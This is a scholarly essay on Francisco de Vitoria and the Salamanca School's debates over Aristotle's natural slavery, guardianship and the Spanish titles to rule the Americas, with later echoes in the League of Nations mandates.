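Aristotle cannot have meant that barbarians were unable to reason at all, as Heath (2008) points out in *Aristotle on natural slavery*, because he credited the Egyptians with inventing mathematics and knew that the Persians had organised an invasion of Greece. Heath concludes that natural slaves lack the ability to weigh everything that matters when deciding how to live well. They may be excellent engineers with firm ideas of right and wrong, but they cannot bring their conduct as a whole into line with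 those ideas. If Heath is right, evidence of cities, workshops and laws would not have been enough to show that the peoples of the Americas were not natural slaves, because Aristotle's barbarians had all these things too. Defending them against Aristotle also required an argument that did not depend on their intelligence.

### From the *Politics* to the Caribbean

John Mair, a Scottish theologian who taught in Paris, was the first to call the peoples of the Americas natural slaves. He did so in 1510, in a commentary on the *Sentences* of Peter Lombard, the standard theology textbook. Castilla Urbano (2020) prints the passage in *The Salamanca School on Slavery*. Mair wrote that the islanders of the Caribbean lived like beasts. He cited the ancient geographer Ptolemy for the view that savage men live on either side of the equator and towards the poles, and thought experience had now confirmed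 it. He concluded that because these people were slaves by nature, the first to occupy their lands could justly govern them.

Mair's conclusion goes beyond his premise. Aristotle's natural slave is supposed to benefit from a wiser master, but Mair gave the right to rule to whoever arrived first, without asking how wise the newcomers were. His appeal to geography could also count against him as a Scot, because Aristotle put the Greeks midway between the spirited but unintelligent peoples of cold Europe and the intelligent but spiritless peoples of Asia. Heath remarks that the theory makes him, as a northern European, a natural slave.

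Mair also argued that the Spaniards had to build forts among peoples he described as meek, until the inhabitants grew used to Christian customs. These peoples, he reasoned, knew no Spanish and would not admit preachers unless an army backed them. He thought it fair to charge the inhabitants for the expensive forts, because they ought rationally to want them. He was already replacing what people had agreed to with what they would agree to if they were wiser.

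Royal advisers soon took up the idea. In the treatise he wrote after the Burgos meeting, Palacios Rubios described some of the islanders as "so inept and incapable" that they did not know how to govern themselves, and called them slaves in a broad sense, born to serve. Bernardo de Mesa, bishop of Cuba, and the Franciscan bishop Juan de Quevedo also appealed to Aristotle. According to Castilla Urbano, none of them developed the idea systematically. He also thinks that Vitoria very probably knew Mair's text, since Vitoria was in Paris when Mair wrote it and often cited Mair's other books. If so, Vitoria was not candid when he told his listeners that he had never seen anything written on the question.

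### The slave without a master

Vitoria made the case against Indigenous dominium stronger than Mair had, by joining Aristotle to Roman law:

1. A slave can own nothing, and whatever he acquires belongs to his master.
2. People who lack the reason to govern themselves are slaves by nature.
3. The peoples of the Americas lack it.
4. So they are slaves and own nothing.
5. A slave who has no master is still a slave, and anyone may take possession of him.
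6. So the Spaniards could take possession of these peoples.

The fifth step deals with the objection that nobody had been the master of these peoples before 1492. Roman jurists held that a slave abandoned by his master and claimed by nobody else does not become free, and that the first person to take him may keep him. Anyone who accepted the comparison could treat the population of a continent as unclaimed property. This argument went further than the Requirement, because natural slaves would have had no lands to keep even if they submitted.

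The argument depends on using the word "slave" in two senses, first for a person whom the law has made someone's property and then for a person with a weak mind. The Roman rule that slaves own nothing applies to legal slaves, regardless of intelligence. A learned Greek whom a Roman bought at auction owned nothing, even though a stupid Roman citizen could own an estate. The comparison with the abandoned slave fails for the same reason. He was already a legal slave when his master left him, but no law had ever enslaved the peoples of the Americas, who were not subject to Spanish or Roman law.

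### Capacity and title

Vitoria gave his answer near the end of the first part of the lecture, after he had argued that these peoples did in fact use reason. He presented it as an account of what Aristotle really meant:

1. Aristotle did not mean that people of weaker mind belong by nature to others and have no dominium over themselves or their goods. That is legal slavery, and nobody is that kind of slave by nature.
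2. Nor did he mean that others may seize their inheritance, enslave them and sell them.
3. He meant that a natural deficiency leaves them in need of guidance, and that being subject to others is good for them, as it is for children under their parents and a wife under her husband.
4. In the same way, when he called people of strong intelligence natural masters, he meant that nature has given them a capacity for rule. He did not mean that they could "arrogate to themselves a sway over others" because they were wiser.
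5. So even if the peoples of the Americas were "as inept and stupid as is alleged", nobody could deny them dominium or class them with the slaves of civil law.

The fourth step draws the most important distinction, between a capacity to rule, which is an ability, and a title to rule, which is a right that other people must respect. An experienced pilot may be the best person to steer a ship, but he cannot take the wheel of someone else's ship unless the owner hires him. In Anthony Pagden and Jeremy Lawrance's English translation, which Castilla Urbano quotes, the intelligent are only "fitted by nature to be princes and guides". Their fitness is a good reason to choose them as rulers, but they have no title to rule until someone chooses them.

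Vitoria explained elsewhere in the lecture why nature alone cannot give one people the right to rule another. When he denied that the emperor was lord of the world, he argued that by natural law people are free except from the authority of fathers and husbands. He held that political power may begin in nature but rests on law, and that nature gives no more reason for Germans to rule Gauls than for Gauls to rule Germans. The same argument would also apply to Castilians and Mexicans.

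Vitoria's comparison with children does not undermine this, even though a parent has authority over a child who never agreed to it, partly because the child's judgment is weak. The parent has that authority by being the parent. A neighbour may be much wiser than the father, and may even be better at raising children, without gaining any authority over the father's son. If the comparison holds, the Spaniards were in the neighbour's position, and they needed to show some relationship to the peoples of the Americas besides being wiser. The comparison with a wife works less well, because Vitoria and his listeners assumed that women needed governing. A reader who rejects that assumption will see only another alleged inferiority used to justify rule.

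Vitoria also remarked that many Spanish peasants differed little from brutes. He was explaining how a poor upbringing can make people seem stupid, but the remark also supports his principle. No one in Castile thought that a clever merchant had a right to take a slow-witted peasant's cottage, or that a count lost his county if his steward was brighter. Spaniards who claimed the Americas on the ground of superior intelligence were applying a rule they would not have accepted at home.

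### What the "even if" covers

Vitoria denied that the peoples of the Americas were stupid, but he argued that they would have dominium even if they were. Defenders of conquest therefore could not show that a house or field had no owner by collecting reports of strange customs and poor reasoning. Vitoria also ruled out selling these people or treating them as slaves under civil law.

Vitoria applied the conclusion to both public and private dominium, writing that neither princes nor private persons could be stripped of what they had. But his argument supports private dominium better than public. He had shown that greater wisdom is not enough to give someone a title to rule. To protect Indigenous rulers, he also had to show that a serious lack of wisdom does not take away a title they already have. His example of children, who own things they cannot manage, showed this for property. He had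 much less support for the same claim about rule, since even a child king needs a regent, and the allegation was that nobody among these peoples could govern.

Vitoria also leaves unclear how severe a deficiency he meant to cover. The opening argument was that these peoples were "utterly incapable of governing" and hardly different from animals, so "as is alleged" could include very severe incapacity. Yet his account of Aristotle concerns people of weak mind, not people with no use of reason. He had said only that the permanently insane, it seems, can have dominium. If a critic had claimed that the peoples of the Americas were literally mad, Vitoria could have replied with that more cautious claim and the evidence that they were not mad.

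Vitoria was describing the position of the native peoples before the Spaniards came. He had not yet considered whether the native peoples could later lose their land or self-rule, for example by wronging someone and being defeated in a just war. He had not rejected slavery either. He wrote that nobody is a legal slave by nature, but this left open all the ways the law could make someone a slave, chiefly capture in war.

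In March 1546 Vitoria wrote about African slavery to a fellow Dominican, Bernardino de Vique. According to Castilla Urbano, he saw no reason why people who bought African slaves in Spain should have scruples, and he thought that Portuguese traders need not find out whether the wars in which Africans had been captured were just. He objected strongly to cruelty, but added that people whose masters treated them humanely were better off as slaves among Christians than free in their own lands. Although in 1539 he had refused to count the benefit of being ruled by one's betters as a reason for enslaving anyone, he now offered it as a consolation for people already enslaved, without asking whether they had been enslaved lawfully.

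### Did Aristotle mean what Vitoria said he meant?

Vitoria had some support in the *Politics*. Aristotle distinguished slavery by nature from slavery by law, and said that natural slaves benefit from having a master. He also doubted whether capture in war makes someone a slave, since the war may have been unjust. According to Capizzi's *The Children of God* (2002), Vitoria read Aristotle charitably, through Aquinas. Aquinas had separated authority that exists to govern people from authority that exists to dominate them, and thought that domination was unnatural between human beings. On this view, natural inequalities of mind give people different responsibilities but don't turn anyone into property. Capizzi thinks Vitoria took Aristotle to mean only authority that serves the governed.

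Most of Aristotle's text counts against Vitoria's reading. For Aristotle, the slave "wholly belongs" to the master and is part of his property. Vitoria's comparison with wives and children is particularly hard to defend, because Aristotle wrote that a man rules his wife and children as free persons, that nature has distinguished women from slaves, and that only barbarians confuse the two. Vitoria also made the slave's good the whole point of the arrangement, whereas Aristotle, as Heath notes, held that the master rules for his own sake and that the slave's benefit is incidental. On Aristotle's view, then, the master has no duty to take in natural slaves for their good, and he may free them when that suits him better.

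The worst difficulty for Vitoria's reading of Aristotle is a passage on how people acquire property. Aristotle counted hunting as a natural way of doing so, and he thought it right to hunt wild beasts and to make war "against men who, though intended by nature to be governed, will not submit". He called such war naturally just. Aristotle therefore thought that the capacity to rule came with a right to impose that rule by force, although Vitoria denied that he meant this.

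Vitoria knew the passage, because he had used the half about beasts to argue that animals have no dominium. He did not mention the other half in his reply to the argument from natural slavery.

Vitoria's reply gives a bad account of Aristotle. It is still a good reply, because the distinction between the ability to rule and the right to rule does not need Aristotle's support. But Vitoria had attributed the distinction to Aristotle, whom his opponents could quote against him, and Sepúlveda soon did.

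### How the School dealt with the hunting passage

Vitoria's followers did discuss the passage. Diego de Covarrubias, a jurist who admired him, accepted in 1547 that Aristotle might have meant men who roam the fields as outlaws, have no political institutions, and can be hunted like the wild animals they resemble. He doubted that the peoples of the Americas were men of that sort. Las Casas later used the same interpretation at Valladolid. It accepts Aristotle's claim but limits it to a kind of people no Spaniard had met.

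Soto changed the reason for the war as well. Castilla Urbano reports that Soto, in an article of *De Iustitia et Iure* on whether one human being can be the master of another, held that Aristotle's remark justifies force only against people who wander like wild beasts, ignore the law of nations and invade what belongs to others. On this account, people may fight them because of what they do to their neighbours. Their lack of reason no longer matters, and a clever people that behaved the same way would be equally open to attack. This probably isn't what Aristotle meant either, but it is a much better rule.

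Soto kept the term natural slavery but little of its meaning. He wrote that all human beings are born free by natural right. The only natural mastery, in his view, is that of quick-witted people over slower ones, and it gives them no right to use the slower for their own benefit. The quick-witted must treat the slower as free and independent, and work for their advantage by teaching and training them. Covarrubias also removed coercion from natural slavery, describing it as submission out of respect and honour, like that of the young to their elders.

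In 1546, the year he succeeded to Vitoria's chair, Melchor Cano stated more bluntly that "no man is slave by nature", because all are born equal. He suggested that Aristotle had perhaps overrated the Greek republic and taken every other people for savages. This was more straightforward than claiming that Aristotle had agreed all along. Yet Cano still thought it naturally better, when people must live in a community, for the most intelligent to govern. This is compatible with Vitoria's distinction if it is advice about whom a community should choose, but it becomes Mair's argument again if the intelligent may come from outside and appoint themselves.

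### From nature to upbringing

Castilla Urbano sees in these writers a shift from nature to culture as the explanation for alleged inferiority. Mair had thought that the peoples of the Americas were born inferior. Vitoria put their apparent stupidity down mainly to "a bad and barbarous upbringing", and Cano also blamed poor education. Juan de la Peña, a later member of the School, rejected the old climate theory, writing that nobody had ever found a nation whose whole people were born mindless because of where they lived. On this account, Indigenous peoples and Spanish peasants both suffered from poor education, and the same remedy would work for both.

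For Castilla Urbano, the School's real achievement, though an unfinished one, was to stop describing the peoples of the Americas as natural slaves. Cano still credited them with only a limited use of reason, and Covarrubias ranked their customs below those of Christians and Muslims. The School had replaced a permanent inferiority with one that teaching could cure. This was a great improvement for anyone facing sale as a slave, but it did less for a people that wanted to go on governing itself, because a ruler who can no longer claim to be a natural master can still claim to be a teacher. Vitoria's distinction between capacity and title protected dominium, which the new explanation of inferiority did not. That distinction applies whether the deficiency comes from birth, from upbringing or from the observer's imagination.

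Neither change amounted to opposing slavery. Soto condemned merchants who tricked Africans into boarding ships. He also rejected the excuse that slavery brought them to Christianity, because people must be free when they hear the faith. But he saw nothing criminal in the trade if people sold themselves or their children freely, and Castilla Urbano finds that none of these writers condemned slavery as such. According to Capizzi, Stephen Brett accuses Vitoria and Soto of abandoning Aquinas's idea of equality and so depriving generations of slaves of their rights, while John Killoran credits Vitoria with principles that make natural slavery impossible. Capizzi thinks both scholars expect too much, since neither Aquinas nor Vitoria had the theological means to condemn slavery as people do now.

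### The right Vitoria left standing

Vitoria immediately qualified the "even if" sentence by granting that "some right to reduce them to subjection" could rest on the same ground. He returned to this, as promised, at the end of his list of possible titles, with one that he dared neither to affirm nor to condemn entirely. Under this title, if these peoples could not run a state, the Spanish monarchs might govern them for their own good, as they would govern infants. He recalled Aristotle's natural slaves and suggested that such peoples "may in part be governed as slaves are".

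This need not contradict what he had said about wisdom. He had denied that wisdom gives a right to rule, but the title he was now considering would come from the needs of the people governed and from the duty of charity towards neighbours who cannot look after themselves. A right based on need covers only what the need requires and ends when the need does, whereas a right based on the rulers' superiority would last as long as they were superior, and they could use it for their own profit. Vitoria accordingly required that everything be done for the benefit of the governed and not merely for the profit of the Spaniards.

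With this qualification, however, Vitoria was not certain that the peoples of the Americas would have kept their governments if the allegation of incompetence were true. They would certainly have kept their property, since a ward still owns his vineyard while a guardian looks after it. But Vitoria was prepared to consider sending governors to their towns and even giving them new lords. A prince whom a foreign king replaces loses public dominium, even if the king acts for the good of the prince's subjects.

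## May the wiser govern others for their own good?

Vitoria left this doubtful title until last, after seven that he accepted. The argument runs as follows:

1. The peoples of the Americas are not wholly without intelligence, but they come so close to that condition that they are unfit to found or run a lawful state.
2. If a people had no intelligence at all, the Spanish monarchs would have a duty to govern it, as if its members were infants.
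3. If an accident killed every adult in a country and left only children below the age of puberty, the monarchs could take charge of the children and govern them while they remained children.
4. People who have been to the Americas report that the adults there are duller than the children of other nations.
5. Everyone must look after his neighbours' welfare, and these peoples are neighbours.
6. So the monarchs might send governors to their towns, and even give them new lords, as long as this clearly benefited them.

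Vitoria was less cautious about this argument than he seems. He had "no doubt" that the monarchs should govern a people whose members all lacked intelligence. He left open whether the same applied to a people that only came close to that condition, and whether the reports about Indigenous peoples were right. Those reports are hard to reconcile with the order he had found in Indigenous affairs earlier in the lecture.

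The story of the orphaned country is persuasive because the children's parents are dead, so the foreign king removes no living ruler and overrides no capable adult. The children will also grow up, so everyone knows roughly when the king's governors must leave. In Mexico and Peru, the Spaniards met living rulers with adult subjects and could take charge only by removing those rulers. If even a few adults in a country can govern, they are the obvious people to look after the rest.

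Vitoria based the title on charity, which for a theologian meant the love of God and neighbour and the duties to help that follow from it. Charity explains why need matters, but not why Castile in particular should respond to it. The French and the adjacent Indigenous kingdom were neighbours in this sense too. Vitoria thought the pope could reserve preaching in the Americas to the Spaniards, but he gave no comparable reason for reserving the care of a helpless people to them.

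### Inés and her uncle

An ordinary case illustrates a guardian's duties, which Vitoria did not spell out. Suppose a widower in Castile leaves a vineyard and a mill to his six-year-old daughter, Inés, and a court appoints her uncle as guardian. In a good year the estate brings in 100 ducats. He spends 40 on pickers and repairs and 20 on her food and schooling. He may make these decisions without asking her, and may overrule her if she wants to trade the mill for a pony. The remaining 40 ducats belong to Inés. He must keep them apart from his own money, account for them, and hand them over with the estate when she comes of age. He may not use them to pay his debts, even if he manages money much better than she does.

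Vitoria used one of these rules himself. According to Pagden's *Las bases ideológicas de la disputa sobre el dominium y los derechos* (2006), he pointed out that the law treats a child's goods as separate from her guardian's, and that children hold them by inheritance because they cannot make contracts. So Inés cannot sign the vineyard over to her uncle. His daily use and control of it do not make him its owner either. Soto distinguished dominium from possession and use because an owner may also sell a thing, give it away or abandon it. If the uncle has to sell a field to save the estate, he sells it for Inés and the money is hers. Twenty years of good management would not change this, because his role depends on the vineyard being hers.

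Her uncle's guardianship ends when Inés can manage for herself, though not necessarily as well as he does. He must give her control of the farm even if she is a poor farmer and he is brilliant.

### What Spain would have had to do

If Spanish rule was to rest on this title, Spain had to meet conditions like those that bind the uncle:

1. The people in question really could not govern itself. Governing less well than Spaniards would have done was not enough, and evidence about the islands of the Caribbean proved nothing about Peru.
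2. Nobody closer, such as capable members of the same people, could take charge.
3. Spain governed for the people's benefit and not merely for Spanish profit.
4. The inhabitants kept their land and goods and what these earned. Spain could recover the cost of governing them but could not live off them.
5. Spain taught them whatever they lacked and left when they had learned it.
6. Spain took up the office without making war on the people it meant to help.

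Vitoria stated outright that such rule must benefit the governed, and warned that "all the danger to soul and salvation" lay in this condition. He implied a time limit when he wrote that the monarchs could govern the orphaned children "so long as they were in that condition". His successor Cano added the requirement of peaceful entry, and the other conditions follow from comparing the governed to wards.

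The encomienda plainly did not serve the good of Indigenous people, since its holders took their labour for profit. Nor did the treasure fleets. *Defending Empire* points out that Vitoria's argument implies Spain could not legitimately ship the silver of Mexico and Peru to Europe to pay for wars against other Christian princes. Vitoria did think the Crown could fairly tax gold and silver leaving the Americas, at a fifth or even more, but guardianship alone would not have justified this tax. He based it on the Crown's discovery of the sea route and its protection of trade, when explaining how Spain could still profit if it had no title to rule at all.

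The Crown also had no one to supervise it. A court could dismiss Inés's uncle if he cheated her, but no court stood above Charles V, and Vitoria relied on the emperor's fear for his soul. A few lines after setting out the title, Vitoria called a grave loss to the royal treasury "intolerable", and no sensible judge would entrust an orphan's estate to a guardian who needed its income that badly.

There was also no independent judge of when the guardianship should end. The law fixes the age at which Inés becomes an adult, so her uncle cannot keep the vineyard by insisting that she is still immature. A nation has no such date, so Spain would have decided whether its ward was ready, even though it would have lost an empire by ending the guardianship.

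### What the ward keeps

Private dominium survives all of this, since a guardian can manage an estate only on behalf of someone who owns it.

Public dominium fares worse, and how much worse depends on which of Vitoria's two measures Spain took. Sending governors to the towns resembles a regency. A regent makes laws and commands armies for a child king, who remains king, so an Indigenous people or its prince would still hold public dominium while Spaniards exercised it. Giving the towns new lords goes further because it replaces the ruler, as if the regent had given the child's crown to someone else. The two measures could be reconciled if the new lords had to leave once the people could govern itself, but Vitoria did not say that they would have to.

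Pagden interprets Vitoria's position as close to regency. Because Vitoria blamed these peoples' alleged failings on their upbringing, Pagden thinks he regarded them as a kind of natural minors, heirs to full reason, who had all their rights but could not yet exercise them. On this reading, the Crown could hold them and their lands in tutelage until they reached the use of reason, but Pagden stresses that this could not give Castile dominium in America. He also describes Vitoria as confident that a child's reason would develop, since Vitoria held that nature never fails in what is necessary. That confidence fits a whole people less well than an infant, who needs only time, because on Vitoria's own theory of upbringing a people's progress would depend on its teachers.

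A right that its holder cannot exercise is worth much less in politics than in property. While Inés waits, the vineyard feeds her, and one day she gets it back along with the savings. A people under guardianship may get fair courts and good roads, but self-rule means making one's own decisions, and a guardian cannot save those decisions for them to make later. Anyone who lives and dies under the guardianship never takes part in governing the country.

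Soto's treatment of children suggests a version of the guardianship argument that is more threatening to ownership. Medieval lawyers sometimes divided ownership of land between a lord, who had "direct" dominium, and a tenant, who had "useful" dominium, the right to use the land and take its fruits. Pagden thinks Soto implicitly accepted a similar division to explain how children can own things: the child holds useful dominium, and the parents or guardians hold direct dominium. If the peoples of the Americas were in the same position, Spain would have held direct dominium over their lands as well as managing them. This fits badly with Vitoria's argument that a ward must be the owner because the guardian is not, and Pagden notes that Spanish Thomists generally rejected the division.

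Vitoria's remark about governing these peoples partly as slaves made matters worse. Castilla Urbano thinks that Vitoria, despite his theoretical efforts, never fully broke with natural slavery and fell back on a guardianship that left these peoples' fate to the Spanish monarchs. Even on a kinder reading, the remark was careless because it gave his opponents a sentence that again linked a weak mind to slavery.

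### Cano's beggar

Melchor Cano replied to the title in 1546 in *De dominio indorum* ("On the Dominium of the Indians"). According to Allemann's *Empire and the Right to Preach the Gospel*, this was one of the last lectures Cano gave at the University of Alcalá before moving to Salamanca. Cano argued that guardianship would be unjustified even if the reports about Indigenous intelligence were true.

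Cano first considered whether wisdom gives a right to rule. In Pagden's account, he thought that Aristotle had confused a state of mind with a legal status. If Aristotle meant only that the wise should govern the foolish, Cano replied, that might well be true, but it would still give nobody dominium, which comes from neither wisdom nor grace. The authority to govern comes from the will of the community, and ownership comes from natural law.

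The comparison with grace is apt. Vitoria objected that if dominium depended on grace, nobody would know whom to obey, and the same problem arises if it depends on wisdom. People can sometimes see who is wiser, but they often disagree, and a king would lose his throne whenever someone wiser came along.

Cano then turned to charity:

1. Acting to secure another person's good is a duty of charity.
2. Duties of charity do not include a power to coerce.
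3. The Spaniards could take these peoples into their care only by conquering them first.
4. So even if these peoples were like children in need of education, the Spaniards could not take them into their care.

Cano compared the Crown to a beggar, who may be due alms but has no power to extract them. The image seems odd, because in Vitoria's argument the Crown is the one offering help. Cano probably meant that someone who ought to be given something may still have no right to take it. A rich man who refuses a starving beggar does wrong, and perhaps a badly governed people that refuses good advice does too, but neither refusal entitles the other party to use force. A debt is different, because a creditor can go to court and make the debtor pay.

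Cano's claim that charity never permits coercion is too strong. If Inés falls into a millstream and fights off a stranger who tries to pull her out, he may drag her to the bank anyway. But his right to use force ends there, and he may not run her vineyard. Her uncle may run it because a court appointed him, and kindness alone would not have given him that right. Cano needs only the weaker principle that charity never gives anyone standing authority over other people. Nobody with the power to do so had appointed Charles V guardian of Mexico. Alexander VI had tried to give Castile jurisdiction there, but Vitoria denied that a pope had civil power over unbelievers.

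Vitoria's own rules on war also supported Cano. He held that there can be no just war where nobody has first done a wrong, and being slow-witted wrongs no one. So if a people refused its guardian, he could not lawfully impose himself by war. If it accepted him, Spain would hardly need this title, because Vitoria thought that a people could lawfully choose a foreign king. A defender of guardianship might answer that people who cannot govern themselves cannot validly choose or refuse a ruler either. But then the guardian could not rely on their acceptance and would again need force, with no wrong to justify it.

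Cano's limit on charity protected Indigenous peoples less than it appears to. He accepted war in defence of innocent people whose rulers kept them from hearing preachers, and Allemann argues that this amounted to a full theoretical justification of the conquest. Cano could answer that defenders of the innocent use force against those who wrong them, whereas a conquering guardian uses force against the people he says he is helping. This distinction is sound, but armies seldom confine their force to the wrongdoers.

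### Help without rule

Soto had already told quick-witted people to teach slower ones as free and independent persons. He took a similar view of preaching in his commentary on Peter Lombard's *Sentences*, published between 1558 and 1560. He wrote that everyone has a natural right to teach others and try to persuade them, but nobody may compel people who do not want to listen. According to Allemann, Soto allowed that Spaniards could gain authority over Indigenous peoples who freely converted and chose the Spanish monarchs as their own, or who abandoned the faith after accepting it, but he did not include lack of intelligence among these grounds.

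Castilla Urbano reports that Las Casas also moved away from the theory of guardianship in the early 1550s. Las Casas attributed Vitoria's "carelessness" about some of the titles to a wish to soften what the emperor's circle had found too severe. He may have been right about the motive, but Charles's order to stop the friars discussing the Indies cannot explain what Vitoria said in his lecture of January 1539, because the order came ten months later, in November.

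Conversion gave theologians another argument for guardianship, one that did not depend on anyone's intelligence. In lectures of 1540, Bartolomé Carranza, who later sat among the judges at Valladolid, considered Indigenous people who had been converted unjustly. Allemann reports his conclusion that the pope had to care for them and entrust that care to a Christian prince, so that they would not go back to unbelief. Vitoria ended his own lecture similarly, saying that after so many conversions it would be neither expedient nor lawful for the king to abandon the administration of these lands altogether. Guardianship on this ground was also harder to end than guardianship of a child, who grows up, because baptism is permanent in Catholic teaching.

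### From wardship to the League of Nations

Later jurists turned Vitoria's suggestion into an early theory of trusteeship, according to *Defending Empire*. The theory became useful again after the First World War, when the League of Nations put former German colonies and Ottoman provinces under the rule of the victors as "mandates". Article 22 of the League's Covenant described the well-being and development of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" as "a sacred trust of civilisation". The governing power had to report to the League every year, a form of supervision that Vitoria's scheme lacked.

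International lawyers of the time wanted a historical precedent for what they called a "suspension of sovereignty", and some found one in Vitoria. They were arguing against nineteenth-century lawyers who held that only civilised peoples formed states, so civilised powers could simply appropriate the rest. Guardianship was moderate compared with annexation, as it had been in 1539 compared with Mair's view that the first Spaniards to arrive could rule natural slaves. In both cases the moderates agreed with their opponents that some peoples were not fit to govern themselves.

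The legal scholar Antony Anghie makes the best-known case for tracing colonial ideas in international law back to Vitoria. He argues that Vitoria's law of nations began an endless process of marking one culture as universal and civilised and another as particular and uncivilised. He also writes that virtually every book about the mandates refers to Vitoria, though Pagden complains in *Defending Empire* that Anghie gives no examples. Anghie's main evidence is the right to travel and trade, but the doubtful title arguably suits his argument better, since it openly rests on measuring one people against another's standard of a proper state.

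Allemann thinks Anghie's reading is too forceful. Following the historian Annabel Brett, he notes that Vitoria called these peoples cowardly and foolish by nature but gave the Spaniards no licence to attack them for it. In one passage Vitoria took these traits as a reason for restraint, writing that such people would understandably fear strangers, so the Spaniards should protect themselves while doing them as little harm as possible. But Allemann also holds that none of the Salamanca theologians seriously challenged the Spanish presence in the Americas, and he recommends looking for their support of empire in less obvious places than their verdicts on the pope and the emperor.

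Vitoria's defenders can fairly say that he raised the title "merely for the sake of argument", as *Defending Empire* puts it, since he hedged at every step when applying it to the Americas. But he was sure of the principle that a foreign king should govern a people that completely lacked intelligence. The use lawyers made of him after 1919 does not show that colonial trusteeship grew out of his lecture, because they already had their theory and were looking for forerunners.

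A better defence is that Vitoria's conditions would have condemned most of what later governments did in the name of trusteeship. Pagden argues that they already condemned Spain, because "care" that took the form of conquest and settlement could not justify even suspending a people's sovereignty, let alone acquiring it. The conditions were strict, but the guardian himself judged whether he had met them. Spain's apologists did not need this fragile argument, because none of the seven titles that Vitoria accepted depended on anyone's lack of intelligence.

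## Do the titles Vitoria accepted take back what he granted?

Vitoria concluded that the peoples of the Americas were true owners with true princes, then asked how they could still have come under Spanish rule. He rejected seven titles to that rule and accepted seven. Under most of those he accepted, a people could lawfully lose the self-rule he had just defended, and under some, its goods and freedom as well.

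### The titles he rejected

| Alleged title | Vitoria's reason against it |
|---|---|
| The emperor is lord of the world | No natural, divine or human law makes him so. Even if he were, he would have only jurisdiction, which would not entitle him to seize provinces or replace their rulers. |
| The pope is lord of the world and gave these lands to Castile | The pope has worldly power only where his spiritual office needs it, and he has no spiritual power over unbelievers. |
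| Spaniards discovered the lands | The first comer acquires only what has no owner, and these lands had owners. |
| The inhabitants refused the Christian faith | Belief is an act of the will, and war cannot produce it. |
| They committed sins against nature | Neither the pope nor a Christian prince has jurisdiction to punish them. |
| They accepted the Spanish king | They did so in fear and ignorance, facing armed men. |
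| God gave them to the Spaniards, as he gave the Canaanites to the Israelites | No miracle supports the claim, and a man who carries out God's judgment may still be guilty. |

*Defending Empire* reports another of Soto's arguments against world lordship. He held that authority over everyone could come only from an assembly in which most of the world agreed to it, and that nobody could imagine such an assembly. Even if one had met long ago, the new discoveries would have cancelled its decision, because the peoples across the ocean had never heard of the Caesars.

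Vitoria's rejection of the papal title also invalidated the Requirement. He thought it absurd that people could reject Christ without penalty and yet face war for rejecting Christ's vicar. He spent less time on discovery, though he noted that it was the only title Columbus had when he first sailed. He wrote that discovery in itself supported seizure no more "than if it had been they who had discovered us".

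Vitoria was more careful about refusal of the faith, because he thought that people could sin by refusing it. Those who had never heard of Christ were not to blame for unbelief. Merely hearing the faith announced did not oblige them to believe either, since Muslims could have announced their own creed in the same way. They were obliged only if people who lived well patiently offered them good arguments, but Vitoria had heard reports of "many scandals and cruel crimes". Even people who sinned by refusing good preaching kept the right to their lands, because their sin did not wrong the Spaniards.

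Vitoria concluded that the Spaniards had no right to occupy these lands when they first sailed there. Any right they gained must have come from something that happened after they landed.

### What a visitor may demand

The first title Vitoria accepted begins with the claim that Spaniards may travel to these lands and live there as long as they do no harm, and that the inhabitants may not stop them. He gave fourteen reasons, which vary widely in quality. The most important is that at the beginning of the world, when everything was common, anyone could go anywhere, and peoples did not mean to end all dealings with one another when they divided the earth. He also argued that all nations think it inhumane to treat visitors badly, and that nobody may punish the innocent as severely as by banishing them. A line of Virgil, in which shipwrecked Trojans complain of being driven off a beach, adds very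 little to the argument.

Vitoria then moved from travel to trade. He held that Spaniards could bring goods the inhabitants lacked and carry away gold and silver, and that native princes could not forbid their subjects to trade with them. If the inhabitants let other foreigners dig for gold on common land or fish for pearls, they had to let Spaniards do the same. Children born there to resident Spaniards could claim citizenship.

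Vitoria derived all this from the law of nations, which he sometimes treated as part of natural law and sometimes as a human agreement. He wrote that if most of the human race had decided that nobody should drive out harmless strangers, the rule would bind even those who objected. He did not explain how anyone knew what most of the human race had decided, when Europeans had only just learned that a large part of it existed.

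### From a refused visit to a conquest

A people that turned such visitors away could end up conquered, by the following steps:

1. Spaniards arrive to travel or trade, and do no harm.
2. The inhabitants try to keep them out. The Spaniards must first reason with them and show that they come as peaceful guests.
3. If the inhabitants use force, the Spaniards may defend themselves and, if they cannot otherwise be safe, build forts.
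4. By denying the Spaniards a right under the law of nations, the inhabitants do them a wrong. A wrong is a just cause of war, so with their sovereign's authority the Spaniards may fight.
5. If nothing else will make them safe, they may seize cities and subject the inhabitants.
6. If the inhabitants still do their best to destroy them, the Spaniards may treat them as sworn enemies, take their goods, make captives of them, and replace their rulers.

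A people defeated in this way could be worse off than one under guardianship, because a ward keeps her vineyard, while the rights of war allow the victor to take private as well as public dominium.

Vitoria attached conditions to almost every step. The Spaniards had to begin with persuasion, keep their response in proportion to the wrong, and not look for "imaginary causes of war". In his second lecture on the conquest, which dealt with the law of war, he added that a victor who has had to occupy towns should return them when peace comes, keeping only what is fair as compensation and punishment.

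Vitoria also held that if the inhabitants attacked because armed strangers frightened them, the Spaniards could defend themselves, but once safe they could not kill, plunder or seize cities. The war would then be just on both sides, for the Spaniards by right and for the inhabitants because of their invincible ignorance. He compared it to the quarrel over Burgundy, which the emperor could rightly fight to recover and the French could defend in the honest belief that it was theirs.

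This allowance would have excused much of the resistance the Spaniards met. A village that saw armed men come ashore could not know whether they were harmless, and often they weren't. Where they did harm, the argument fails at its first step, because Vitoria gave rights only to visitors who do no harm.

The fifth step is harder to defend. Vitoria described the sixth as war "no longer as on innocent folk", which implies that a people could lose its cities at the fifth step while still innocent. He permitted this where the Spaniards could not be safe in any other way. But they could usually have been safe by returning to their ships, which he didn't consider because he thought they had a right to be there. The whole chain therefore rests on the assumption that a harmless visitor who has been told to leave may stay and fight.

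The Spaniards would also have decided for themselves whether they had reasoned with the other side long enough and whether its fear was excusable. Vitoria held that a prince fighting a just war thereby becomes the judge of his enemies and may punish them according to their guilt. He had denied the emperor and the pope jurisdiction over these peoples, but the king of Spain could acquire it by going to war with them.

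### Preachers, converts and allies

Vitoria derived the right to preach from the right to travel. If Spaniards may visit and trade, they may also teach the truth to anyone willing to listen. Nobody may make war on inhabitants who allow this, whether they convert or not. But if rulers or people block the preachers, or kill and threaten converts, Spaniards may fight until they can preach safely, and may install new rulers if there is no other way. Vitoria argued that obstruction wrongs the Spaniards and also keeps from a ruler's subjects something he has no right to withhold.

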